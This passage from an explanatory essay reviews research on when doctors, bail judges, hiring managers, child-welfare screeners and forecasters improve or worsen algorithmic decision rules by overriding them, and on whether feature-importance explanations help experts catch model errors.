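Doctors compare less well with PERC, a checklist that clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present. Among 8,138 patients in a 2008 study, it cleared 24% and missed about 25 of the 561 emboli (clots in the lungs). Doctors put the chance of an embolism below 15% in 67% of patients, and this group included about 160 of the emboli. However, the researchers chose the 15% cutoff, and a doctor who thinks a patient has a 10% chance of an embolism may well order a blood test, so many of the 160 would not have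 gone home undiagnosed.

Doctors treating a child with a head injury must decide whether to order a CT scan, which can reveal bleeding but exposes the child to radiation. A 2010 study by Crowe and colleagues, also in the review, covered 1,065 children. Doctors left 81% unscanned and missed an injury in 0.5% of those. A rule called CHALICE would have left 54% unscanned and missed 1.4%. This comparison may make the doctors look more accurate than they were, because the researchers identified injuries from hospital records. The records would show no injury for a child who had a small bleed but recovered at home without ever having a scan.

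*Accuracy of Clinician Practice Compared With Three Head Injury Decision Rules in Children* (Babl, Oakley and colleagues, 2018) avoided much of this problem by following children prospectively and counting only clinically important brain injuries, which are less likely to go unnoticed. Of the 160 such injuries, CHALICE would have caught 148 and a second rule, CATCH, 147. Babl and colleagues concluded that where clinicians are already accurate and order few scans, these two rules and a third, PECARN, had limited potential to improve detection and might increase the number of scans. A hospital that scans most children with minor head injuries could still benefit from a rule.

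### Doctors who see the rule's result

In most of these studies, doctors made their judgements without using the rule, so they did not override it. Only five of the 46 comparisons by Sanders and colleagues involve clinicians who had access to a rule and could depart from it.

| Condition and rule | Patients | Cleared by clinicians | Cleared by the rule alone | Missed by clinicians | Missed by the rule alone |
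|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism, Geneva score | 277 | 53% | 55% | 5.5% | 13.2% |
| Pulmonary embolism, Wells score | 277 | 53% | 59% | 5.5% | 11.7% |
| Clot in a leg vein, Oudega rule | 1,002 | 21% | 50% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Appendicitis, Fenyo score | 830 | 63% | 66% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Neck injury, Canadian C-Spine Rule | 1,974 | 38% | 43% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows concern the same patients, whose doctors saw only the Geneva score. Sanders and colleagues class the Wells comparison as a tie. Of the other four comparisons, clinicians did better in two because they missed fewer diagnoses, and the rule did better in two because it cleared more patients at the same miss rate. The family doctors assessing patients for leg clots were especially cautious and cleared fewer than half as many as the Oudega rule. This record is much more even than the one for probation overrides, but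 it doesn't show that doctors improve on a rule whenever they depart from it.

Studies of CT scans for pulmonary embolism are less favourable to doctors. *Yield of CT Pulmonary Angiography in the Emergency Department When Providers Override* (Yan, Ip and colleagues, 2016) examined a hospital whose ordering software gave advice based on the Wells score. The odds that a scan found an embolism were nearly twice as high when doctors followed the advice as when they overrode it. The gap was smaller among inpatients at Mass General Brigham, where 18.3% of scans found an embolism when doctors followed the software and 14.2% when they overrode it, according to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces use of CT for pulmonary embolism*.

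*Comparing 'clinical hunch' against clinical decision support systems* looked back at 1,566 scans from one emergency department. Scans that bypassed PERC found an embolism 6% of the time, compared with 18% for those that followed it, and the three other rules showed the same pattern. However, of the scans doctors ordered on a hunch, with no rule recorded and no preliminary blood test, 15% were positive, close to the 17% average for all scans.

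These figures show that patients with higher risk scores have more emboli, as they should if the rule is valid. They don't show that the doctors chose badly among the patients scored as low risk. That would require comparing the low scorers they scanned with the low scorers they didn't, as with probation overrides. The doctors also found an embolism in 14% of the scans they ordered by overriding the rule, which is far too many to dismiss the overrides as useless.

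Cowley and colleagues describe a more direct test by Reilly and colleagues, who studied a rule for suspected acute cardiac ischaemia. When doctors ignored or overruled the rule, a smaller share of patients without the condition were spared the intervention than if the doctors had followed it every time.

Doctors may also judge patients correctly and then not act on that judgement. In a 2002 study of 647 people with ankle and foot injuries, doctors thought only 38% needed an X-ray, and they missed one of the 41 fractures. Following the Ottawa ankle rules would have meant X-raying 76% and also missing one fracture. Yet in a French randomised trial that Sanders and colleagues cite, emergency doctors using their own judgement X-rayed 99.6% of patients, compared with 79% under the rules. The doctors in the 2002 study probably knew that everyone would have an X-ray anyway, so they could say a patient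 didn't need one without risk. Doctors who have to decide whether to send a patient home without an X-ray must worry about missing a fracture.

### Admitting patients with a low HEART score

The largest recent study of medical overrides concerns chest pain. The HEART score gives a patient 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five components.

| Component | What earns points |
|---|---|
| History | How strongly the patient's account suggests a heart problem, in the doctor's opinion |
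| Electrocardiogram | Abnormalities in the heart's electrical activity |
| Age | One point from 45, two from 65 |
| Risk factors | Smoking, diabetes, high blood pressure and similar facts |
| Troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases | One point above the normal limit, two from three times the limit |

Doctors can usually send home a patient whose HEART score is below 4 out of 10. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,392 such patients at six American emergency departments between 2021 and 2023, and counted a hospital admission as an override. Doctors admitted 2,101 patients, or 6.3%. The table shows what happened within 30 days to the patients who were admitted and those who were not.

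| Event | Admitted (2,101) | Sent home (31,291) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 10 (0.48%) | 20 (0.06%) |
| Heart attack | 1 (0.05%) | 11 (0.04%) |
| Stent or similar procedure | 24 (1.14%) | 43 (0.14%) |
| Bypass surgery | 5 (0.24%) | 6 (0.02%) |
| Any of these | 40 (1.90%) | 80 (0.26%) |

Doctors admitted 6.3% of the patients, and this group included a third of those who had an event. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race or ethnicity, hospital, total HEART score, heart failure and kidney disease, the odds of an event were still 5.16 times as high in admitted patients as in those not admitted (95% confidence interval 3.40 to 7.82). Adding the doctor's decision to a model with the other variables raised its AUC from 0.80 to 0.83. Wang and colleagues conclude that overrides add prognostic information to the score. Federal probation officers did not show this skill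 when they raised low scorers to high risk.

Admission probably produced some of the events, because doctors can easily test an admitted patient's coronary arteries, find a narrowing and insert a stent, which counts as an event. The same narrowing in someone at home might go unnoticed for years. Stents and bypass operations account for about three-quarters of the gap between 1.90% and 0.26%, while the recorded rates of heart attack are almost identical.

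The heart attack figures may be too low, though. In both groups the four kinds of event add up exactly to the total, so each patient appears in only one row. Stents are a common treatment for heart attacks, so some of the patients listed under stents may also have had a heart attack.

Deaths are harder to explain by extra testing. Death or heart attack occurred in 0.52% of the admitted patients and 0.10% of those sent home, which is also about a fivefold difference. But there were only 42 events, too few for Wang and colleagues to adjust the comparison, and the deaths counted could be from any cause. Heart failure and kidney disease were each almost four times as common among the admitted patients, so some of those patients may have died of illnesses unrelated to their chest pain.

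The researchers could also have missed events among people who went home and later visited a hospital outside the system. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the researchers would have to have missed more than 500 events among those sent home, on top of the 80 recorded, for the two groups to have equal rates. The doctors therefore very likely identified a sicker group, although the true difference in cardiac risk may be well below fivefold.

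### Was the information already in the features?

Some of what the doctors knew was in the patients' records, but the score recorded it too coarsely. A 50-year-old with three risk factors scores 3, and so does a 40-year-old with one risk factor and a troponin level four times the limit, though the second case is much more alarming. The doctors evidently saw the difference, because they admitted 19 of the 21 patients with two points for troponin.

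The score also did not reflect changes in troponin over time, because the researchers calculated it from the last reading. At five of the hospitals the limit for men was 78 ng/L, so a man whose level rose from 20 to 60 would have received no points, although a doctor would want to know why it had tripled. Troponin had changed by at least 15 ng/L in 4.9% of the admitted patients and in 0.1% of those sent home.

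Wang and colleagues' abstract lists the troponin trend among the adjustments, but their final model omits it and includes the total HEART score rather than its five components. The figure of 5.16 therefore counts information that a better formula could use as part of the doctors' contribution. Refitting the model with the components and the trend would show how much the doctors' decisions still add. At most 223 of the 2,101 admitted patients had a raised or changing troponin level, so doctors must have had other reasons for most overrides. But Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 40 events occurred among those patients.

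Factors that had little to do with the patient's heart also influenced the overrides. After adjustment for the recorded features, the odds of admission were about five times as high at the most cautious hospital as at the least cautious. Black and Hispanic patients had 25% to 30% lower odds of admission than white patients. Their recorded event rates were also lower, but patients who are admitted less often have fewer chances to receive a stent, which could lower those rates.

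Even the overridden patients were at fairly low risk. Their event rate was 1.90%, close to the 1.6% that an earlier review of more than 11,000 patients found for everyone with a low HEART score. Wang and colleagues don't give the event rate for patients who scored 4 or more, so readers can't check whether the admitted patients resembled that group.

### Why doctors have a better record

The results differ from those in probation partly because of how researchers measure outcomes. Close supervision after a correct override can prevent the arrest that would have shown it was right, while admitting a patient after an unnecessary override can lead to a stent that makes it look right. Most of the medical comparisons also test independent judgement, while the probation studies test what staff did after seeing a score.

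There are also good reasons to expect doctors to judge better than probation officers. Any clot is already in the lungs when the doctor examines the patient, whereas an arrest depends on events over the next two years that nobody can observe yet. The doctor can watch the patient breathe, ask another question or repeat a blood test, and may learn something that the rule doesn't include. A probation officer also meets the person, but often overrides the score because of factors it already includes.

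Doctors also learn about many of their mistakes sooner. A CT scan can confirm or exclude an embolism within hours. But the feedback is incomplete, since a doctor may never hear about a patient who went home and became ill elsewhere. Even with this feedback, emergency doctors have given too much weight to salient symptoms such as chest pain.

Doctors have more room to improve on their rules because many medical rules, unlike probation scores, consist of a few criteria and are designed to miss almost nobody. Meeting a single criterion is therefore enough for a test to be recommended. Under CHALICE, for example, any child who meets one criterion should have a scan, however well the child seems. This caution produces many false alarms, some of which a doctor can recognise by examining the patient.

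A rule like PERC deserves more deference when it clears a patient than when it does not. Only 1.3% of the patients it cleared had an embolism, so a doctor needs a strong reason to disagree. About 91% of those it did not clear had no embolism either, which leaves far more room for judgement. Yet in the CT and HEART studies, doctors overrode the rules by adding scans and admissions for patients classified as low-risk.

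## Do some decision-makers override well?

If most probation officers make a score less accurate by overriding it and a few make it more accurate, an average across all officers hides the few, and a ban on overrides would lose their contribution. To identify them, researchers need to observe many decisions by each person on comparable cases. Bail courts are a good place to look because they often assign judges to defendants almost at random. However, their records have a serious gap because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court and stayed out of trouble if released.

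In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed a way to deal with this gap. They studied 62 judges who heard 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The detailed figures come from their 2023 working paper, whose main results match those of the published version.

By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm adds up points for features such as age and prior arrests, and recommends detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges can override it for any reason. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The jailed group includes people who could not pay the bail the judge had set.

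### The defendants nobody observed

A lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict one even if both are equally good at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she releases 80% of her defendants, they ask what would have happened if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The measure for judge *j* is

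$$\Delta M_j = M_j - E[Y^* \mid a(X) \le s_j]$$

Here *M* is the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released, and *a*(*X*) is the risk score. The cut-off *s* is the score at which the algorithm would release as many people as she did. *Y*\* is 1 if a defendant would commit misconduct when released and 0 otherwise. A positive result means the judge did worse than the algorithm. If she overrides only to release more or fewer people, and otherwise keeps to the algorithm's ranking, the result is zero.

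The second term is hard to calculate. In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. The algorithm would also release 80, but only 70 of these are the same people, and 9 of the 70 commit misconduct. The judge jailed the other ten. If none of the ten would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 9/80, or 11%. If all of them would have, it is 19/80, or 24%, so the judge could be better or worse than the algorithm. The real data are just as inconclusive, because either 0% or 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm under the same two extreme assumptions.

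Random assignment helps because other judges released people like the missing ten. In this city, the judge who hears a case depends on the shift, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants. The algorithm would release the 80 lowest-scoring defendants out of every 100. Suppose the misconduct rate among those released from this group is 12.5% for judges who release 80% of the group and 13% for judges who release 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 13.5% at a release rate of 100%, which is the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate. The first judge's rate of 15% is 1.5 percentage points worse.

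Angelova and colleagues drew such lines for a range of score cut-offs, so they had a comparison for every judge's release rate. The line ended at a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing.

### Nine judges in ten did worse

After allowing for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse when both released the same share of defendants. On average, the overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

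The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. The researchers measured fairness as the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who would have behaved equally well. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm.

The table shows how the main results change with the method and with the definition of misconduct.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
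|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curved line instead of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Only new arrests count | 89% | 84% |
| Only missed court dates count | 76% | 20% |
| Offences weighted by their cost to society | 91% | 80% |

The first result is fairly secure. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the lines don't have to extend far beyond the data. When Angelova and colleagues extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and, for everyone else, made the assumption most favourable to the judges, 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Weighting offences by cost also answers the objection that judges might tolerate missed court dates to prevent serious crimes.

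The comparison with random release is much less secure. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everyone. For both figures to be right, the defendants whom judges jailed, about 17% of the total, would have had a misconduct rate of about 9% if released. Yet they averaged 16 prior arrests, twice as many as those released. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, which becomes about six points for the jailed group, so their true rate could have been much higher. With the curved line, the implied rate for this group is only 2%, which is hard to believe.

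Money bail could explain why the jailed defendants were less risky than their records suggest. More than a third of the released defendants had to pay to get out. If two equally risky people receive the same bail and only one can afford it, the other stays in jail. The judge's overrides then partly reflect a judgement about defendants' finances, which the report she receives doesn't cover.

### What the better judges did differently

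Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. This definition of high skill is generous, since it includes a judge with an 80% probability of doing worse. The high-skill group heard 21% of the cases. Its misconduct rate was on average 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above.

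Some judges could have entered the high-skill group by luck. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's performance in the first and second halves of her cases. The correlation between the two halves was 0.64 after they corrected for noise, so the differences between judges persist at least partly. This doesn't establish that the same judges did better than the algorithm in both halves.

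The high-skill judges did not override significantly more or less often than the others. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict skill. Former police officers were 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers tested about nine characteristics, and this result was no longer statistically significant when they included them all together.

Both groups also used the algorithm's own features in almost the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from these features, much as Dawes did with his models of judges. Both models had slightly higher misconduct rates than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. Systematic misuse of the algorithm's features accounts for only about 0.7 of the low-skill group's 3.5 points.

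Judges had information that the algorithm didn't use. The table compares defendants with the same risk score and recorded features.

| Fact about the defendant | Change in chance of release, high-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| Address in another state | −3.3 points | −9.1 points |
| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 |
| Charged with violence against an adult | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Aggravating factor noted by court staff | −0.5 | +2.3 |

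According to Angelova and colleagues, the first two facts are of little use for predicting misconduct and the last two help to predict it, although they don't publish the results behind this claim. The low-skill judges reacted more strongly to the uninformative facts and less appropriately to the informative ones. But adding such facts to the imitation model of these judges accounted for only 1.0 of the gap's 3.5 points. The rest looks like inconsistency, meaning that the judges treated similar defendants differently for no reason that helped to predict misconduct.

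Some of the inconsistency came from judges' reactions to other cases. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, but over the following four shifts low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. The difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = 0.064). Across all judges, release rates fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 points for white defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct among those released.

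The high-skill judges also required money bail less often as a condition of release (by 9.9 points), and more often ordered drug or alcohol treatment (by 9.3 points) or supervision (by 12.8 points). This is a problem for the whole comparison because the method assumes that a defendant's behaviour does not depend on which judge releases him. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at choosing whom to release. Some of the 10% may therefore owe their results to the conditions they set rather than to better predictions.

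Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race and sex. These answers fit their choice of conditions, but the sample is small and the questions were about setting money bail.

### Managers who hired against the test

Hiring managers' overrides can be judged sooner. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that fill simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. After introducing the test, the firms hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants, and 445 managers could follow or ignore the ratings. The main outcome was how long new employees stayed, because these firms pay for weeks of training and half of the workers leave within about three months.

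An exception occurs when the manager hires an applicant with a worse colour while one with a better colour goes unhired. Suppose two green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. Hiring both yellows would make four exceptions, the maximum, because each yellow would be hired over two greens. Hiring one of each makes one exception, a rate of 25%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

Hoffman and colleagues found that when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points), that manager's hires stayed for about 6% less time, compared with hires by managers at the same location who had similar applicants. The researchers had reasoned that if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions would hire better people. Introducing the test had lengthened job tenure by about 25% at locations with an average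 exception rate, but only by about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it.

The records don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions could be cases where green applicants turned the job down. The result held when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also compared workers hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants from the same group whom managers passed over and hired later. Greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that difference could be due to chance.

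Hoffman and colleagues had records of output per hour for a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that exceptions led to more productive workers. These records therefore do not support the idea that managers accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers.

The study compares managers by how often they made exceptions, so it doesn't show that every manager overrode badly. A manager who made only a few, excellent exceptions would still fit its conclusion. Capping exceptions might help a firm on average, but a court couldn't identify its worst judges by counting their overrides, because the bail judges' override rates did not indicate their skill.

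### Screeners who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how people respond when a score is wrong. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk that a child would later enter care or be reported again. The fault wrongly set some inputs to zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the staff's decisions.

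When the score shown was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases that they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate reports labelled as above a certain risk, but they were less likely to investigate when the label was wrong. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label, and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault.

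They were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the highest score range, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct scores.

The staff could have got these results without noticing an error, because they could listen to the caller and read the family's records, which contained the correct values of the inputs that the software had set to zero. Someone who ignored the score and read the file would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases. But the staff as a group did not ignore the score, since they investigated 58% of the reports that belonged in the highest-risk category before it was introduced and 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the staff had learned to judge such cases before the score existed, and that staff trained with it might be less able to manage without it.

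This is good evidence that people can compensate for missing or faulty inputs, as the intensive-care clinicians did when they questioned coma scores. It is weaker evidence that the staff could improve on a correct score, because the correct score was the standard for most of the comparisons. The decision to provide services is a more independent check, but another social worker makes it, and it doesn't show what happened to the families that nobody investigated. The study also pools the staff's decisions, so it can't show whether some staff corrected errors better than others.

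### Planners who adjusted forecasts

Companies that forecast demand usually let planners change the computer's forecast, and the planners learn within weeks or months how much customers bought. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with the outcomes at four companies. At three of them, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average, a better record than that of the judges or the hiring managers.

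Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy most, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues saw this as a sign of optimism.

The effect of size makes sense if planners make large changes for specific reasons. A planner who doubles a forecast probably knows about a promotion that the model doesn't include, while one who adds 2% may only be reacting to last month's figures. Small changes also can't improve a forecast much. Suppose the model predicts sales of 1,000 units and customers buy 1,100. Raising the forecast to 1,020 removes only 20 of the 100 units of error.

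A planner with a good reason to adjust a forecast can still adjust it too much. An adjustment reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the correction needed. Suppose the model forecasts sales of 1,000 units, and the planner raises the forecast to 1,250 because of a promotion. If actual sales are 1,100, the planner was right that sales would rise, but the error has grown from 100 units to 150. The federal probation officers also overcorrected when they raised people's risk levels too far.

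Large overrides are not better everywhere. A planner who doubles a forecast will soon have to explain any unsold goods, but a probation officer can easily move someone from low to high risk without any new information.

### Information, selection and feedback

Useful overrides in these studies usually relied on information the model lacked, such as a promotion or the correct value of a faulty input. But having extra information was not enough. The low-skill judges received the same reports as the high-skill ones, and the hiring managers could interview applicants as well as see their test results. The person also has to be able to tell which extra facts predict the outcome, and most of the judges apparently could not.

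People may also override for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which some workers have better information than an algorithm and others have worse. Only the better-informed workers should ever override it. But following the algorithm can make a worker look unskilled, which gives the less-informed workers a reason to override too. For example, a manager who always hires whomever the test recommends might reasonably worry that the firm will stop paying for her judgement.

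Fear of blame can also lead people to follow a recommendation instead of overriding it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can presumably point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. Judges may therefore follow recommendations they believe are wrong, so a low override rate doesn't prove that they agree with the algorithm.

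Differences in feedback could explain why people in some occupations override better than those in others. Planners find out whether their adjustments were right, while the hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired. Bail judges can learn only about the defendants they release. But feedback doesn't obviously explain why some judges are better than others, because more experienced judges were no more likely to be in the high-skill group.

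Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. This feedback alone could lead judges to see illusory correlations, as the clinicians who interpreted drawings did. A judge who hears about five homeless defendants who missed court would also need to hear about the homeless defendants who appeared, and about how often defendants with homes missed court.

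A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them. The average judge in this study released about 500 defendants in almost three and a half years. With that many cases, chance alone typically moves a judge's misconduct rate by about 1.6 percentage points, as much as the high-skill group's average advantage over the algorithm.

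## Does seeing feature importances help experts override at the right moments?

If courts and hospitals can't easily identify who overrides well, they could try to help everyone choose better moments to override. The usual proposal is to show feature importances with each prediction. If a cardiologist sees that a high score rests mainly on C-reactive protein, and knows that the patient has a dental abscess, they could reject that score and accept the next one.

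Overriding a model when its feature importances look wrong improves accuracy only if they look wrong much more often for incorrect predictions than for correct ones. In an invented example, a model makes yes-or-no predictions for 1,000 patients and gets 900 right. A doctor reverses every prediction whose feature importances look wrong to her. If they look wrong for 20% of predictions, whether or not the prediction is correct, she fixes 20 errors and spoils 180 correct predictions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 74%. If they look wrong for 60% of the errors and 5% of the correct predictions, she fixes 60 and spoils 45, so accuracy rises to 91.5%. With a model this accurate, her reversals raise accuracy only if the feature importances look wrong more than nine times as often for errors as for correct predictions.

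Doctors need help to spot errors. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis but no feature importances, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong suggestions and 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. The other physicians did worse, at 17% and 42%. Radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI system, but the supposed source didn't affect their diagnostic accuracy.

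### Clinicians and a biased model

In a 2023 trial, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians reject bad predictions. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each participant saw predictions from an ordinary model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for three others. About half also saw a heatmap, which shows local feature importances by colouring the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. Without any model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate.

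| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With heatmaps, clinicians recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points they lost to the biased model. This difference was not statistically significant (95% CI −2.7 to 7.2), but the trial doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. Clinicians who saw the heatmaps still did much worse with the biased model than with no model.

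The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia detector. For one patient without pneumonia, the heatmap highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae. These were plainly the wrong reasons to diagnose pneumonia, but some clinicians still did.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

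Showing people how a model works can make them worse at spotting its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices in New York. In the first, about 1,000 people saw identical predictions from a linear model that used either two features or eight, and half of them also saw its coefficients. Another group had no model.

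The two-feature model added $350,000 to the predicted price for each bathroom, so the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The second and third bathrooms alone added $700,000. Anyone who looked at both the coefficient and the number of bedrooms could see that this was too much, but people who saw the coefficients corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, produced the same result.

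Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and the coefficients made no difference to how well they corrected the model's price. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model's price when there was no warning, but had no significant effect when there was one. People who saw the warning also corrected the model's price more overall.

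These participants were not experts, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms without a warning. But the researchers did use the coefficients to work out which apartments the model would overprice. Similarly, researchers found the asthma rule in the pneumonia model by reading its rules, not by judging one patient at a time. Someone with time to examine a model can search for cases it would get wrong, while someone making a decision has to recognise that the current case is one the model would get wrong.

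### How people read importances that contradict them

Feature importances can also change what people believe about the features. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested this on 607 laypeople and 153 experts from the German real-estate industry.

The laypeople played an investment game. They could keep 10 units or invest them with a stranger, receiving 20 units if the stranger repaid and nothing otherwise. They saw ten of the stranger's traits, such as patience and competitiveness, and a model's prediction of whether he would repay. Some also saw LIME bars showing how each trait had contributed to the prediction. People who saw only the prediction made the more profitable choice 63.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who also saw the bars.

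Much of the harm came from how participants treated competitiveness. They already thought that highly competitive people were less likely to repay, and the bars showed that the model also weighed competitiveness against repayment. But the model sometimes predicted that a very competitive person would repay, because other traits outweighed this one. Participants who saw the bars overruled 46.5% of these predictions, compared with 21.2% for those who didn't. The published accuracy figures imply that nearly all of these predictions were right. The participants seem to have counted competitiveness twice, as probation officers may do when they raise a risk level because of a drug problem that the score already includes.

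Beliefs about other traits changed unevenly. Participants initially relied most on agreeableness, which the bars showed to be almost irrelevant. They gave it less weight while the bars were visible, but went back to relying on it when the bars were gone. They continued to give extra weight to competitiveness and patience, though, where the bars had supported what they already thought.

The study of experts measured beliefs directly. Participants used sliders to state how much a balcony, the city, or the local share of Green voters added to an apartment's price per square metre. Some then saw a model's predictions with SHAP values for these features, and all of them stated their beliefs again. Bauer and colleagues describe the later belief as a weighted average:

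$$\text{later belief} = a \times \text{earlier belief} + (1-a) \times \text{SHAP value}$$

An expert who ignores the explanation has *a* = 1, and one who adopts it completely has *a* = 0. The researchers estimated the two weights separately, so they don't have to add up to 1. The table shows the estimated weight on the SHAP value, depending on whether it had the same sign as the expert's earlier belief.

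| Expert's confidence in the earlier belief | SHAP value had the opposite sign | SHAP value had the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

A high share of Green voters had a SHAP value of about +€652. This would move a confident expert's belief toward that value by about €290 if she thought such districts were more expensive, but by only about €95 if she thought they were cheaper. Confident and unconfident experts responded almost identically to explanations that supported their beliefs, but differed in how much they discounted explanations that contradicted them. The estimates for confident beliefs are based on only 222 observations.

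Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because a rational learner would give the explanations the same weight whether or not they fit her beliefs. That standard is too strict if the expert doesn't know how reliable the model is. When an unfamiliar model contradicts something she has good reason to believe, the contradiction is some evidence that the model is wrong. A pharmacologist should give little weight to a chart that shows a proven blood-pressure drug raising blood pressure. But this defence works only if the expert's confidence reflects knowledge, and Kahneman and Klein agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right.

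The experts also applied their new beliefs in places where these might not hold. The model covered Frankfurt and Cologne, but the experts later priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different housing market. In a district with few Green voters, those who had seen SHAP values estimated €3,140 per square metre on average, compared with €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. Their estimates were not significantly more or less accurate. However, domain judgement is a useful check on a model because it is independent of the model. An expert who has absorbed the model's explanations is less able to provide that check, because her later agreement with its ranking may only repeat what she learned from it.

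### Plausible explanations of wrong predictions

Because of confirmation bias, an expert tends to trust a prediction when its explanation agrees with what she already believes. If plausible explanations accompany right and wrong predictions equally often, that agreement won't help her tell which predictions are right, and she will do no better than the doctor whose accuracy fell to 74%.

The intensive-care model used an oxygen ratio partly as a sign that a patient was on a ventilator. Clinicians also ranked the ratio first, so an importance chart would have reassured them even when this use of the ratio made a patient's score wrong.

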